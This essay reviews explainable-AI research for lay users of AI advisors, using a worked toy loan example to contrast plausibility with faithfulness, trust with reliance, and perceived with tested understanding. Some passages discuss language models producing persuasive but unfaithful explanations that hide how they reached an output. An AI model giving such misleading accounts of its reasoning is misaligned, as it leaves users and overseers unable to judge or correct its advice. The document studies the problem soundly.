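# Explaining AI advice to non-experts: trust, understanding and ethical aims

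## AI advisors, their explanations and the people who read them

An AI advisor is an AI system that recommends a decision but leaves a person to make it. Such systems now advise people on whether to apply for a loan, how to save, whether a symptom needs a doctor and whether a legal claim is worth pursuing. Many attach an explanation to the advice, such as a percentage, a list of factors, a comparison with another person's case or a paragraph of prose. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that designs and studies these explanations. Much of its early work was for engineers who wanted to find faults in their own models. The person who receives a loan advisor's recommendation is more often a non-expert, or lay user, meaning someone who uses or is affected by an AI system and has no training in AI or in the subject of the advice.

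An explanation can help a non-expert understand AI advice better, make them more willing to act on it, or both. If it only makes them more willing to act, they become more confident in the advice without being better able to judge it.

### Why the models need explaining

The model inside an AI advisor is usually a mathematical function with many adjustable settings. A computer tunes those settings until the function's outputs match a large set of past cases, such as old loan applications and their outcomes. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, so nobody can look up the rule behind a given piece of advice. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, observe that even data experts often see such models as "black boxes". Models built from simple parts can also be hard to interpret. Ferrario and Loi (2022)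 point out in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* that a decision tree with a thousand nodes, or a weighted sum of hundreds of variables and their interactions, is arguably no easier to interpret than other models. In more complex models, the effect of one input can also depend on all the others, so a question like "how much did my debts count?" may have no single answer.

Developers therefore often leave the model unchanged and add a separate procedure that generates an approximate explanation afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that any such explanation loses information, so for some inputs it will differ from what the model did.

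### One refusal, five explanations

Take a loan advisor, invented for illustration, whose model is small enough to write out. It gives each application a score, and it predicts refusal for anyone below 60 points. The average applicant scores 66. Our applicant earns £24,000 where the average is £28,000, which costs 4 points. Debts of £6,000, against an average of £2,500, cost 7. Two missed payments cost 6, and seven years in the same job, where four is average, add 3:

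66 − 4 − 7 − 6 + 3 = 52

The advice is to expect refusal. The applicant must decide whether to apply anyway, wait, or try another lender. Here is the same advice with five different explanations.

| Type of explanation | What the applicant reads |
|---|---|
| Confidence number | Chance of refusal: 84%. |
| Feature importance | Existing debts −7, missed payments −6, income −4, time in job +3. |
| Counterfactual explanation | With £4,000 less debt, you could expect approval. |
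| Similar past case | Last year an applicant with an income of £25,000, debts of £5,500 and one missed payment applied. The lender refused. |
| Free-text rationale | Your borrowing is already high for your income, and your missed payments suggest that another monthly repayment would be hard to manage. |

The confidence number shows how firm the prediction is but not the reason for it. Feature importance lists the inputs that most affected the output. In this toy model the list is exact, because each input has its own points. For a real model, a method such as LIME has to estimate the list. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results.

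A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. This applicant needed 8 more points and loses 2 for each £1,000 of debt, so £4,000 less debt would have been enough. An extra £8,000 of income would also have been enough, and somebody had to choose which of the two to show. A feature list doesn't show which changes would reverse the decision. Missed payments are second on this applicant's list, but without them the score would be 58, which is still a refusal.

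Some explanations show the reader a similar case from the model's training data and leave them to work out which similarities matter. Others are free-text rationales, which give reasons in ordinary prose and are now usually written by a language model.

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) asked 19 lay people in a British city to think aloud about invented cases, including loan refusals. The cases used four styles of explanation: feature importance, counterfactuals, similar cases and statistics about the applicant's demographic group. One participant accepted that debts were relevant but thought a "minus 7" for them was out of proportion. Another approved of a refusal because the counterfactual gave the applicant alternatives. One objection to similar cases was that one person's failure does not predict another's, and one participant thought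 the group statistics gave nothing to act on.

In the online experiments that followed, the style of explanation affected people's sense of justice mainly when they could compare several styles. Among 325 participants who each saw a single style or no explanation, differences between the scenarios obscured any effect of the explanations. Another 65 participants saw all four styles side by side, and their sense of justice did vary with the style. Actual applicants get only one explanation, so they, like the 325, have nothing to compare it with.

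### Convincing and accurate are different things

Of the five explanations, the free-text rationale sounds most like a loan officer, but it is partly false. "High for your income" compares debt with income, while the toy model scores each separately and adds the points. The rationale has plausibility (how convincing an explanation seems to its reader) but lacks faithfulness (how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output).

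Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse an explanation's plausibility with its faithfulness to the model's reasoning. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation. Readers cannot tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones by inspection, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would need no explanation.

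Good results don't prove that an explanation is faithful either, as one of their thought experiments shows. Suppose a system highlights random meaningful words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Such a system might be quite useful to a loan applicant who only wants to know whether to believe the advice, but it would be worthless to one who wants to know what to change.

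Language models have made the problem more pressing because they are best at producing fluent prose. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes their answers as often highly plausible but not necessarily faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, adds that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide a model's use of spurious correlations or unsupported evidence. Unfaithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers use indirect tests instead, and according to the thesis, the results can vary with the task and the model.

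### Trust, reliance and the need to check

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on the system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the person follows the advice. If the loan advisor recommends against applying, one applicant may trust it but apply anyway because the car has to be replaced this month, while another may doubt it and still give up. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Overreliance means following incorrect advice, and disuse means ignoring correct advice.

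Trust also differs from trustworthiness, as Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) stress in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, a survey of the experiments. Trustworthiness is a property of the system that would justify trusting it. Trust is an attitude, and people often trust untrustworthy systems. The survey traces most work on trust in AI back to the organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who in 1995 defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party".

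Ferrario and Loi define trust as relying on something with little or no checking. They call it simple trust when the person has no belief about whether the system deserves it. A person can also believe that a system is trustworthy and still check it. Full trust, which they call "paradigmatic", combines that belief with the absence of checks. It is justified when good evidence supports the belief. It is warranted when the system's actual trustworthiness causes the belief, so that a less trustworthy system would have inspired less trust. If an applicant follows advice to drop a loan because the advisor's website looks professional, their trust is neither justified nor warranted.

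This makes "explainability fosters trust" a demanding claim, because the explanation would have to give people good grounds for believing the system is reliable, and that belief would have to give them good reason to check it less. Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations do either. Tests on many past cases can establish reliability without any explanation. Ferrario and Loi argue that explanations are good for catching errors. In their example, a dermatologist disagrees with an AI system about a skin lesion and asks which parts of the image counted most. The important pixels turn out to lie far from the lesion, so the dermatologist rejects the advice. Here the explanation helped the dermatologist check the AI more, which on this account means trusting it less. It also made the doctor and AI together more reliable, and a patient may well have reason to trust that pair.

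Ferrario and Loi's argument concerns what would justify trust, and they acknowledge that it does not settle how explanations affect people in practice. It also depends heavily on the dermatologist's training. A skin specialist knows that pixels far from the lesion should not matter, but an applicant who reads "existing debts −7" has no comparable knowledge of whether 7 is too much. The use of explanations that Ferrario and Loi find most defensible may therefore be the one least available to non-experts.

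### The chain that early explainable AI took for granted

Early work in the field was more hopeful. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, wrote the hypothesis down: good and satisfying explanations let users develop a good mental model, meaning their understanding of the system, and a good mental model lets them develop appropriate trust and perform well. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) gives much the same sequence as the evaluation framework of the XAI programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the terms used above, it runs:

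explanation → understanding → deserved trust → appropriate reliance

Each arrow is a claim about people that experiments can show to be wrong. In the arrow from explanation to understanding, "understanding" can mean perceived understanding, which is how well people say they understand the system or its advice, or tested understanding, which is how well they do on questions with right answers, such as predicting what the system will output next. An explanation may raise one without changing the other. The arrow from understanding to deserved trust fails if trust rises just as much for a bad system as for a good one. The last arrow fails if more trusting people also follow more of the wrong advice.

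Explanations sometimes improve both people's understanding of an AI and their performance with it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports a study from the DARPA programme in which people played a small version of the strategy game StarCraft II with AI helpers that they could use or ignore. After explanations, the players better understood when the AI would do well or badly, and their joint performance improved. The study found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations. But these players had a strong incentive to learn the AI's weaknesses and a chance to use what they learned, while someone who consults a loan advisor once has much less of either.

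Elsewhere the evidence is only self-reported. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts that explained the outputs of various models, with and without text written by a recent language model. On five-point scales, the text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 and trust by 0.26, and people with the least exposure to explanation tools gained most. Statistically, perceived understanding accounted for almost all of the gain in trust (0.24 of the 0.26). This is consistent with explanations raising trust by improving understanding, but the experiment did not test whether people understood the charts as well as they felt they did. The participants were also not typical non-experts, since about three in five said they used explanation tools at least weekly.

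*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) offers limited evidence from people who worked through loan approvals with two AI systems. Average trust rose from 2.98 out of 5 with no explanation to 4.22 with interactive explanations. The presence of an explanation influenced novices most, while experts' trust was calibrated across both systems.

Visser and colleagues judge the experimental evidence for what others have named the "explainability-trust hypothesis" to be mixed overall. One reason is that the hypothesis leaves out cases where an explanation exposes a fault and so should lower trust. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) also questions whether explanation comes before trust, and argues that people may have to trust a system precisely because it is difficult to explain.

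The chain also made it easy to overlook that people want different things from an explanation. The ethical objective is that it respects the person's rights and autonomy, including the ability to contest a decision. The epistemic objective is that it gives true beliefs, understanding and well-founded trust. The consumer objective is that it satisfies the user and makes the service easy to accept and use. If every link in the chain held, one good explanation would do much to meet all three objectives. If a link fails, an explanation can meet the consumer objective but not the epistemic one, as when an applicant feels well informed and trusts the advisor but could not say what would change its output.

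### The same explanation, different readers

Hoffman and colleagues had already argued that what counts as an explanation depends on what the user knows and needs. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) studied the effect of training in AI by comparing 96 students on a university AI course with 83 people, recruited online, who had no knowledge of programming or AI. The task was fictional, so no participant could be an expert in it. Participants imagined themselves stranded on another planet, dependent on robots to fetch food across a field of boulders and a river of lava. In six videos they watched three robots succeed and fail with identical moves but different commentary. One robot gave reasons in prose, another only announced its actions ("I will stand still"), and the third displayed a column of unlabelled numbers, which were the system's estimates of how good each available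 action was.

Participants then ranked the robots on understandability, confidence, intelligence, friendliness and whether they deserved a second chance, and wrote down why. The robot that gave reasons ranked highest overall. Surprisingly, the AI students ranked the robot that gave numbers as more intelligent than the one that made announcements, even though they found the announcements easier to understand. Only a small minority worked out what the numbers were for. Others took them as a sign that an algorithm was at work, or expected to use them later to find faults. Even a correct reading would not have told them why the system preferred an action, since the numbers show only which action it rates highest.

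People without an AI background preferred the announcements to the numbers on every measure except intelligence, where they showed no preference. Their comments may explain the exception, as some took the figures as a sign of precision or of a mind beyond their own. One wrote of the unintelligible output, "I deemed it to be intelligent". Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers, the students because numbers were familiar and the others because they were not. Among people without an AI background, however, this faith did not extend to confidence in the robot or to giving it another chance. The study is limited as a test of cause because the researchers could not assign people to a background at random, so other differences between the groups may have played a part. Participants also only watched and ranked, with no advice to follow or reject.

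Still, a person who admires a figure because they cannot read it is moving the wrong way along the chain, since their higher opinion of the machine comes from a lack of understanding. The researchers had included the bare announcements as a baseline with no explanatory content, but people without an AI background found them reassuring because the robot did what it had announced and so seemed to be working properly.

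## Three kinds of objective and the frameworks that join them

The robot that only announced its moves gave no reasons for them, but it reassured people without an AI background. Its commentary therefore did well on the consumer objective and badly on the epistemic one. Whether the commentary was a good explanation depends on its purpose, and companies that build AI advisors usually want one explanation to serve several purposes.

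Several parties have an interest in the explanation that comes with a loan refusal. The applicant wants to know what to change, or whether the lender has made a mistake. The lender would like the applicant to accept the decision and stay a customer. A regulator wants a reason it can check against the law. *Explainability won't save AI*, an essay from the think tank Brookings, observes that developers, domain experts, users and regulators need different things from explanations, and that meeting one domain's goals often leaves another's unmet. But the applicant usually sees a single letter or screen, so the same few sentences have to satisfy all these parties.

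### A framework that starts from the recipient

In *Good Explanation for Algorithmic Transparency*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020) tried to work out what would make such an explanation good. The four researchers, all at Carnegie Mellon University, came from marketing, business analytics, business ethics and philosophy. They point out that calls for transparency, including the "right to explanation" in the EU's data protection law, assume we already know what a good explanation is. They found surprisingly little research on this question for AI systems.

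Their framework draws on philosophy, psychology and interpretable machine learning, the branch of computer science that tries to make models and their outputs understandable. Its central idea comes from pragmatic theories of explanation in the philosophy of science, according to which a good explanation suits the recipient's goals. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *New Framework Helps Consumers Understand Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020), the researchers combined psychological, ethical and computer science perspectives to identify features of an explanation that might matter to the recipient. One feature is whether the explanation is global, covering applicants in general, or local, covering this applicant. For the toy loan advisor, "debts weigh more than income" would be global and "your debts cost you 7 points" would be local.

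All three objectives appear in this work. The right to explanation belongs to the ethical objective and understanding to the epistemic one. The consumer objective is the most prominent. The abstract of the longer version of *Good Explanation for Algorithmic Transparency* warns that companies could lose users' trust and willingness to use their systems if outputs go unexplained, and it offers managers a guide to fostering trust and adoption. This emphasis fits poorly with the work's pragmatic starting point. If an explanation is good when it suits the recipient's goals, greater trust counts in its favour only when it would help the recipient. Someone a bank has turned down, for example, has no obvious reason to want to trust its algorithm more.

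### The loan experiment

To show the framework in use, the researchers recruited 1,205 US adults through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants imagined applying to a regional bank for a car loan, which an algorithm would approve or reject. The material came from the German Credit Data, a public set of 1,000 profiles of good and bad credit risks. The researchers randomly assigned each person an approval or a rejection. Some people learned only the outcome. Others also received an explanation, and the information in these explanations varied in six ways. It could include, for example, how employment, the length of the credit or the instalment rate had affected the decision. Everyone then rated understanding, intuitiveness, fairness and satisfaction.

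The university's account mentions no screening for knowledge of AI or lending, so most participants were presumably non-experts. The bank had already decided, so they had no advice to follow or reject. The experiment therefore concerns people affected by a decision and provides no evidence about reliance on advice.

Participants whose loans were approved rated the explanation more highly than those whose loans were rejected, whichever type they saw. The researchers suspect that people who get what they want may not care about explanations, and suggest that firms concentrate on explaining bad news. The result also casts some doubt on the ratings, since approval does not make an explanation more informative. The ratings probably reflected some pleasure at getting the loan.

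Among people with approved loans, those who saw a decision tree (a branching chart of questions that ends in a decision) gave lower ratings than those who saw no explanation. The researchers suggest that the tree made the system look too simple, because people expected a bank to use something more sophisticated. If so, people gave lower ratings because the explanation was easy to follow. The comparison is loose, though, because people who saw no explanation had little to rate except the outcome.

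Explaining a neural network (a model made of many connected layers of simple calculations) to people with rejected loans improved their ratings of intuitiveness and fairness only if the explanation had both a global and a local part. This is the closest reported result to a finding about level of detail. But an explanation with both parts is also longer, so it is hard to tell whether people valued the two perspectives or just the extra content.

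Neither the two abstracts nor the university's account reports that more detail raises trust but not understanding. Both abstracts list trust among the measures, but none of the three results that the university describes concerns trust. Participants rated their own understanding and took no test, so only perceived understanding was measured. Cheng, Wang and colleagues measured both perceived and tested understanding when they gave 199 people different interfaces for explaining a university admissions algorithm.

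### Intelligible to whom, and for what

The philosopher David Danks, one of the four researchers, also co-wrote a more theoretical paper for the same conference, *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks* (Zhou and Danks, 2020). Zhou and Danks argue that accuracy and intelligibility both matter only as far as they help people reach their goals, and that people have different goals for the same system. They therefore reject the argument that intelligibility is a luxury. According to that argument, intelligible models are a subset of all models, so the best intelligible model can at most equal the best model overall, and because the subset is usually small, insisting on intelligibility nearly always reduces accuracy.

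They sort people by those goals. *Affectees* are people whose goals the system affects but who cannot operate or alter it. At most they control the inputs, so they need to know how a different input would have changed the output. *Users* work with the system for their own purposes, so they need to know what it does and under what conditions it stops working well. *Engineers* want to change the system, so they need to know its internal process. With face recognition, an Affectee would ask which aspects of their appearance or the lighting led the system to identify them, while a User would ask when an identification is reliable.

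The information for Affectees can be entirely correct without describing the system's internal workings. Zhou and Danks give the example of a system that outputs x² − y². It might square both numbers and subtract, multiply (x − y) by (x + y), or use any of infinitely many other methods. Anyone who knows the formula can predict the effect of changing x without knowing which method the system uses. Similarly, a counterfactual explanation of a loan decision can state exactly what would have changed the output without describing how the model produced it.

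It can also describe the model accurately but mislead people about the world. Zhou and Danks note that removing a symptom might change a medical system's diagnosis without curing the disease. Similarly, £4,000 less debt would change the model's prediction for our applicant from refusal to approval, but the model could be wrong that people with less debt repay more reliably.

Someone who consults a loan advisor is both a User of the advisor, because they have to decide whether to believe it, and an Affectee of the lender, because they want a loan. Zhou and Danks accept that one person can have the goals of several groups, but suspect that this will rarely cause problems. They argue that the information for different groups is mostly compatible, and that people tend to switch quickly between sets of goals rather than hold them all at once. Problems seem more likely with loan advice. A person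 who visits the website once may need to be told both that "this advisor is often wrong about self-employed people" and that "with £4,000 less debt you could expect approval". These statements are compatible, but each one adds to the detail the person has to take in.

Zhou and Danks's account also implies that a false statement can make a system more intelligible if believing it helps someone reach their goals. They mostly have simplifications in mind. For example, a slightly wrong picture of a face recognition system does no harm if the errors concern only conditions that its user never meets. They still recommend truth as the default.

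In the toy loan advisor, a harmless falsehood can quickly become harmful. The free-text rationale described the applicant's borrowing as "high for your income", though the model scores debt and income separately. An applicant who believes this will correctly conclude that less debt or more income would help. But suppose the applicant also learns that £4,000 less debt would be enough, which would leave debts of £2,000 on an income of £24,000, a ratio of one twelfth. If the decision depended on that ratio, an applicant who kept debts of £6,000 would need an income of £72,000. The real figure is £32,000. An applicant who believed the higher figure might give up, even if they could have reached £32,000 by taking a better job.

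Zhou and Danks also argue that asking people whether they understand a system measures only "descriptive" intelligibility, meaning whether the system seems intelligible to them. They think it matters more whether people have the understanding their goals require. This understanding need not be conscious, they add, since someone may learn from repeated experience when to use a system without being able to state the rule. By this standard, the ratings in the loan study that Danks co-wrote don't show whether any of the explanations made the algorithm intelligible.

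### Explanation as help with inference

*Explanatory pragmatism* (Nyrup and Robinson, 2022) develops a similar idea for medical AI. In general terms, it defines explaining as communication that aims to give an audience some relevant understanding, and understanding as the ability to draw the right inferences. By this definition, someone who has memorised the facts in a computer textbook but cannot work out that a broken hard disk stopped the machine does not understand computers.

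The purpose determines which inferences count. In one of their examples, Mo understands his fridge well enough to keep food fresh in it. When it breaks, he says he does not understand it and wishes Jill, who can repair it, were there. The fridge and Mo's knowledge of it are the same, but the relevant purpose has changed.

In their definition, an explainer can explain something to an audience to the extent that the explainer can give the audience information that enables it to draw the inferences about that thing that the purposes of the conversation require. To apply the definition, they ask who the audience is and why it needs the explanation, what it must be able to infer, what information would make that possible, and who will provide that information.

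The explanation our loan applicant needs depends on their purpose. To decide whether to apply today, they need the advisor's record on similar applicants, so they can infer how likely it is to be wrong. To get approval next year, they need a counterfactual about things they can control, so they can infer which changes would be enough. To dispute a mistake, they need a list of the inputs, so they can notice that the lender has recorded a missed payment that never happened. None of the five explanations from the previous section supports all three inferences.

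Nyrup and Robinson deliberately take the relevant purposes from the people discussing whether the system is explainable, whose purposes may differ from the audience's. Other accounts start from what an audience wants to know, whereas theirs leaves room to argue about what the audience *should* be able to do. For example, a regulator can fault an explanation that would not let an applicant dispute a refusal, even if the applicant has no interest in disputing it.

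The definition also helps to identify why an explanation fails. The explainer may keep information secret, the audience may not know the vocabulary, or the model may be too complex to reason about. Even a simple rule may not help, as Nyrup and Robinson show with a system that predicts congestion at a road junction from activity in one set of camera pixels. If the pixels are scattered across several cameras, they match nothing in our understanding of traffic. If they show a turn-off onto a main road to the junction, the prediction makes sense, and we can guess that roadworks might make it less reliable. If they show a car park in another part of the city, we know what the system uses but not why it matters. Similarly, a non-expert applicant who reads that "time in job" added 3 points may understand the words but not know why a lender would care.

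Nyrup and Robinson suggest that simplifying the system, or improving the audience's ability to reason about it, can be better than giving people more information. They also cite a hospital tool for detecting sepsis. The clinicians who used it had little interest in what had caused a patient's sepsis, since the treatment was the same regardless. They wanted to know what data the model used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support.

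### Lists of aims

Other researchers have produced lists. The most detailed one for consumer products comes from work on recommender systems, the software that suggests films, music or things to buy. Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff distinguish seven aims of an explanation, which Tintarev (2023) sets out in a lecture:

- transparency: show how the system works
- scrutability: let users point out the system's mistakes
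- trust: make users more confident in the system
- effectiveness: help users choose well
- persuasiveness: get users to try or buy something
- efficiency: help users decide faster
- satisfaction: make the system easier or more enjoyable to use

Trust on this list means more confidence in the system, whether or not the system deserves it, so it serves the consumer objective and not the epistemic one. Persuasiveness is an explicit aim, whereas Nyrup and Robinson regard using explanations to manipulate people into trust as parasitic on the proper function of explanations, much as lying depends on people generally expecting the truth. *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* acknowledges that the seven aims can be incompatible and focuses particularly on the trade-off between effectiveness and satisfaction. It concludes that evaluators must state which aim they are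 investigating and choose their measures accordingly.

Jin, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Users*, started from the people who receive explanations. They collected eleven goals from earlier research, such as calibrating trust, detecting bias, learning from the AI and improving one's own outcome, and asked 32 people about them in interviews that averaged 67 minutes. The tasks were estimating a house price, checking diabetes risk, deciding whether to buy a self-driving car and preparing for an exam on birds. Participants first said what information they would want for a given goal, then chose and ranked cards showing different forms of explanation. The researchers recruited people without technical knowledge of AI or data science, but some may have known a lot about houses or health.

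The kind of explanation people wanted varied with their goal. Participants chose feature importance more than half the time for eight of the eleven goals, while counterfactuals suited only a few goals. Those who wanted a better outcome looked for things they could control and ignored the rest. Those who disagreed with the AI mostly wanted to know why, but some who agreed with it had no use for an explanation, and one said they would "not even waste my time" on it.

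However, what people prefer may not be what would help them. To decide how far to trust the AI, participants sensibly asked about its accuracy. But some also took a large training dataset as a sign of experience, even though a large dataset can still contain few people like the user. Participants also tended to read feature importance as a list of independent causes, which it isn't necessarily. An interface that gave them what they asked for could meet the consumer objective without correcting these mistakes.

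Jin and colleagues also asked about conflicts between the objectives of the AI's decision, as distinct from those of the explanation. In one scenario, a prediction of diabetes also determined the person's insurance premium. Participants wanted to be able to intervene, and saw explanations as a way to argue for or against an objective. This comes close to the ethical objective, since they wanted reasons so they could contest a decision.

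*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), the final list from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes that a system should give evidence or reasons (explanation), that its intended audience should be able to understand them (meaningful), and that they should correctly reflect how the system produced its output (explanation accuracy). The system should also operate only within the limits of its design and when it is confident enough (knowledge limits). Explanation accuracy is what the previous section called faithfulness. Phillips and colleagues separate it from decision accuracy because a system can correctly explain how it reached a wrong decision, or misdescribe how it reached a right one.

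The knowledge limits principle has no close counterpart in the seven aims. In NIST's example, a system for identifying birds replies that it can find no bird when given a picture of an apple, and that the image is too poor to identify the bird when given a blurred picture of one. By the same principle, a loan advice system trained only on data about salaried employees would decline to advise someone who was self-employed. This would protect non-experts from some bad advice without requiring them to know how to judge it.

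Phillips and colleagues are also the most explicit about level of detail, which they describe as a range from sparse to extensive. An accurate, detailed explanation may be useless to many readers, and shortening it for clarity may leave it incomplete. The alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" gives no reason for the warning, and they consider this appropriate because a wide audience has to act fast. An engineer looking for a fault needs far more detail. The example does not show how much to tell a loan applicant, who has time to read but little training.

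In the table, "partly" means that a framework touches on an objective without making it a test of a good explanation.

| Framework | Ethical objective | Epistemic objective | Consumer objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Partly: a right to explanation is a motive, and participants rate fairness | Partly: perceived understanding only | Covered: satisfaction, trust and adoption |
| Zhou and Danks | Partly: Affectees have a moral claim to an explanation | Covered: the understanding that a person's goals require | Omitted, except that understanding may raise trust |
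| Nyrup and Robinson | Partly: it can enter as a purpose that somebody defends | Covered: the ability to draw relevant inferences | Omitted |
| Seven aims (Tintarev) | Partly: scrutability | Covered: transparency and effectiveness | Covered: satisfaction, persuasiveness, efficiency and trust |
| Jin and colleagues | Partly: detecting bias and arguing against an objective | Covered: calibrating trust, learning, resolving disagreements | Mostly omitted: practical goals, but not satisfaction |
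| Phillips and colleagues | Omitted as a principle, though they cite legal duties to explain | Covered: meaningful, explanation accuracy and knowledge limits | Omitted |

The frameworks serve the ethical objective least well. Scrutability lets a user correct a recommender system, and Jin and colleagues' participants wanted to argue back, but none of the frameworks requires a company to reconsider its decision. Whether people have a right to reconsideration depends on what institutions owe them, and a theory of good explanation alone is not enough to settle that.

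### When the aims conflict

A designer could accept all six frameworks and still not know which aim should take priority. Suppose a lender finds that applicants like the free-text rationale much better than the list of points. The rationale is then the better choice for satisfaction, but the list is better for transparency. NIST's principles support both choices, since the rationale is easier to understand and the list is more accurate. Phillips and colleagues say the relative importance of their principles depends on the context, the users' requirements and the task, so the lender could cite the context to justify whichever explanation sold more loans.

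Nyrup and Robinson concede that their framework does not settle such trade-offs. They argue that it is useful because it forces people to state their disagreement openly and debate it as one about values. Otherwise, the lender and its critics might keep arguing over which text is the "better explanation" when one side means more satisfying and the other more informative.

Nyrup and Robinson test this position on a hard case adapted from the philosophers Kitcher and Salmon. An AI system predicts that a patient will not recover from a coma, and the relatives, who believe in astrology, ask why. If the only purpose is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, an account of the position of the stars is a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but reply that people normally also want the story to be true, and the astrological one is not. If somebody insisted that coherence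 was enough, a critic could object that giving patients and relatives only a coherent story is paternalistic and potentially manipulative. They consider this a stronger criticism than disputing whether the account counts as an explanation.

The reply works well for critics outside the company, because a regulator or consumer group can name a purpose the lender never considered, such as spotting an error in one's file, and show that the explanation doesn't serve it. It gives applicants less protection when the discussion happens inside the company. If the relevant purposes come from whoever is discussing the system, and those people are product managers, the applicant's purposes count only if one of the managers raises them. Medicine has a widely accepted principle that patients should receive truthful information about their condition. A critic of a loan advisor would have to show that its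 users are owed something similar.

Even so, the pragmatic approach gives companies less freedom than it may seem to. Once a lender says its explanation is meant to help applicants improve their chances, the explanation's success depends on whether applicants can work out what to change, which a high satisfaction score would not show.

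## Feeling that one understands and passing a test of it

A lender that wants to know whether applicants can use an explanation to work out what to change has to test them on a task that requires it. Asking them whether they understood the explanation is easier, and many studies do only that. The two methods can give different results, even for the same people and the same explanation.

### Four ways to measure understanding

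The simplest measure is a rating scale. Participants read a statement such as "I understand how the model works" and mark how far they agree, usually from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. This measures perceived understanding, which is useful to a company that wants to know whether its customers feel well informed. The ratings have no right or wrong answers, so they can't be used to test whether participants understand the model.

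Researchers can test understanding by showing participants a new case and asking them to predict the system's output. They can also keep the case but change one input, asking, for example, whether the loan advisor would still predict refusal if the applicant had £2,000 less debt. The second kind of question is closer to what someone who plans to apply again needs to know.

Neither kind of prediction checks whether people know what an explanation leaves out. Small, Xuan and colleagues propose questions that do in *Helpful, Misleading or Confusing* (2023). In their example, a loan applicant reads that a lender rejected the application because of the applicant's income, then judges whether a higher monthly repayment would change the decision. The possible answers are "true", "false", "can't say" and "don't know". The explanation doesn't mention repayments, so the best answer is "can't say".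 "Don't know" means the applicant is unsure what the explanation implies. Small and colleagues count knowing what an explanation lacks as part of understanding it. They also propose asking separately how confident people are in each answer, which would identify those who are confident but wrong.

### A higher rating with the same score

The applicant to the toy loan advisor has 52 points and needs 60. Suppose the applicant takes a short test twice, first knowing only that the advisor predicts refusal, then after reading the free-text rationale, which mentioned missed payments and borrowing that was "high for your income". One question concerns a cousin who earns £26,000, owes £6,500, has missed no payments and has been in the same job for four years. The model gives the cousin 66 − 2 − 8 = 56 points, so it predicts refusal for the cousin too.

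| Question | Right answer | Before the rationale | After the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would the advisor predict for the cousin? | Refusal | Approval (wrong) | Refusal (right) |
| What would it predict for the applicant without the missed payments? | Refusal, with 58 points | Approval (wrong) | Approval (wrong) |
| Does it take time in the job into account? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell (right) | No (wrong) |
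| Test score | 3 out of 3 | 1 out of 3 | 1 out of 3 |
| "I understand how the advisor works" (1 to 5) | | 2 | 4 |

After reading the rationale, the applicant notices that the cousin's debts are also a quarter of income and correctly expects a refusal, although the model never compares debts with income. The rationale doesn't mention time in the job, so the applicant wrongly concludes that the advisor ignores it, when time in the job added 3 points. The applicant has gained one right answer and lost another, while the rating has doubled.

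The applicant has some reason to give the higher rating, because they can now connect the refusal with facts about their own life. But a researcher who used only the rating, or asked only about the cousin, would call the rationale a success.

### Why people overrate their understanding

Psychologists described this kind of overconfidence long before AI advisors became common. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil gave the name "illusion of explanatory depth" to people's belief that they understand how things work in more depth than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure, in which participants first learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers. Then they wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, answered a question that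 required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

People rated their understanding of a mechanism, such as a zip, lower after trying to explain it. Their knowledge had presumably not changed, so the first rating had been too high. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), stories (such as film plots) or procedures (such as cooking pasta).

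One possible reason is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker. They want instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. If a question about mechanism is hard, people may answer the easier question about use instead. Similarly, an applicant who knows where to enter their income and what the result means could honestly agree with the survey item "I understand how the model works".

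Chromik, Buchner and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for an illusion of understanding among non-technical users of a system that predicted whether borrowers would default. Forty people took part in moderated sessions and 107 took part online. They saw feature-importance explanations of individual predictions and had to infer from these how the model behaved in general. Their perceived understanding fell once the researchers examined it.

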